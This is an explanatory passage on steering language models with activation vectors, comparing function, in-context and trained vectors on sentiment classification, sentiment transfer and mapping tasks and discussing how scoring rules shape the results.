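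If the reviews were evenly split between positive and negative, always answering "positive" would be right half the time. GPT-J scored 4.8%, so it must rarely have produced either label, and the low score doesn't mean that it misread the reviews. Five examples with shuffled labels raised its accuracy from 0% to 74.6% without any vector. As with athletes and their sports, those examples could only show which words to use. Adding the in-context vector to them gave about the same accuracy, 72.5%.

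A vector that works well for sentiment transfer would work poorly for classifying sentiment. It pushes the model towards positive words, so at a high strength the model might label every review positive. Classification needs a vector that makes both labels more likely without favouring either.

Scoring can't explain the reversal by itself, because both methods are scored by the same rule on each task. Function vectors made sentiment transfer worse even though the classifier would have accepted any positive text. They also still outperformed in-context vectors on mapping tasks in Brumley and colleagues' natural sentences, where the scoring was more lenient.

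The scoring rule could still favour in-context vectors indirectly, because Brumley and colleagues chose the best-scoring vector for each task. A classifier gives high scores to strong, blunt steering as long as the text remains varied enough to pass the entropy test. In a mapping task, the same steering fails if it produces the wrong word. Function vectors had only one strength, so they couldn't benefit from this selection.

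Yang and colleagues tested a trained vector under both kinds of scoring. Besides exact-answer tasks, they used questions that offer a choice between a short-sighted option and one with better long-term rewards. ChatGPT rated the model's written answers on a ten-point scale for how well they reflected the short-sighted choice. Answers produced with the trained vector received higher average ratings than those produced with function vectors, task vectors or examples in the prompt. The trained vector also did best on the exact-answer tasks, although it acted on only one token at one layer. They tested only one loosely judged behaviour, and the vector had been trained to favour such answers, but the results suggest that the split between kinds of task depends partly on how researchers make the vectors.
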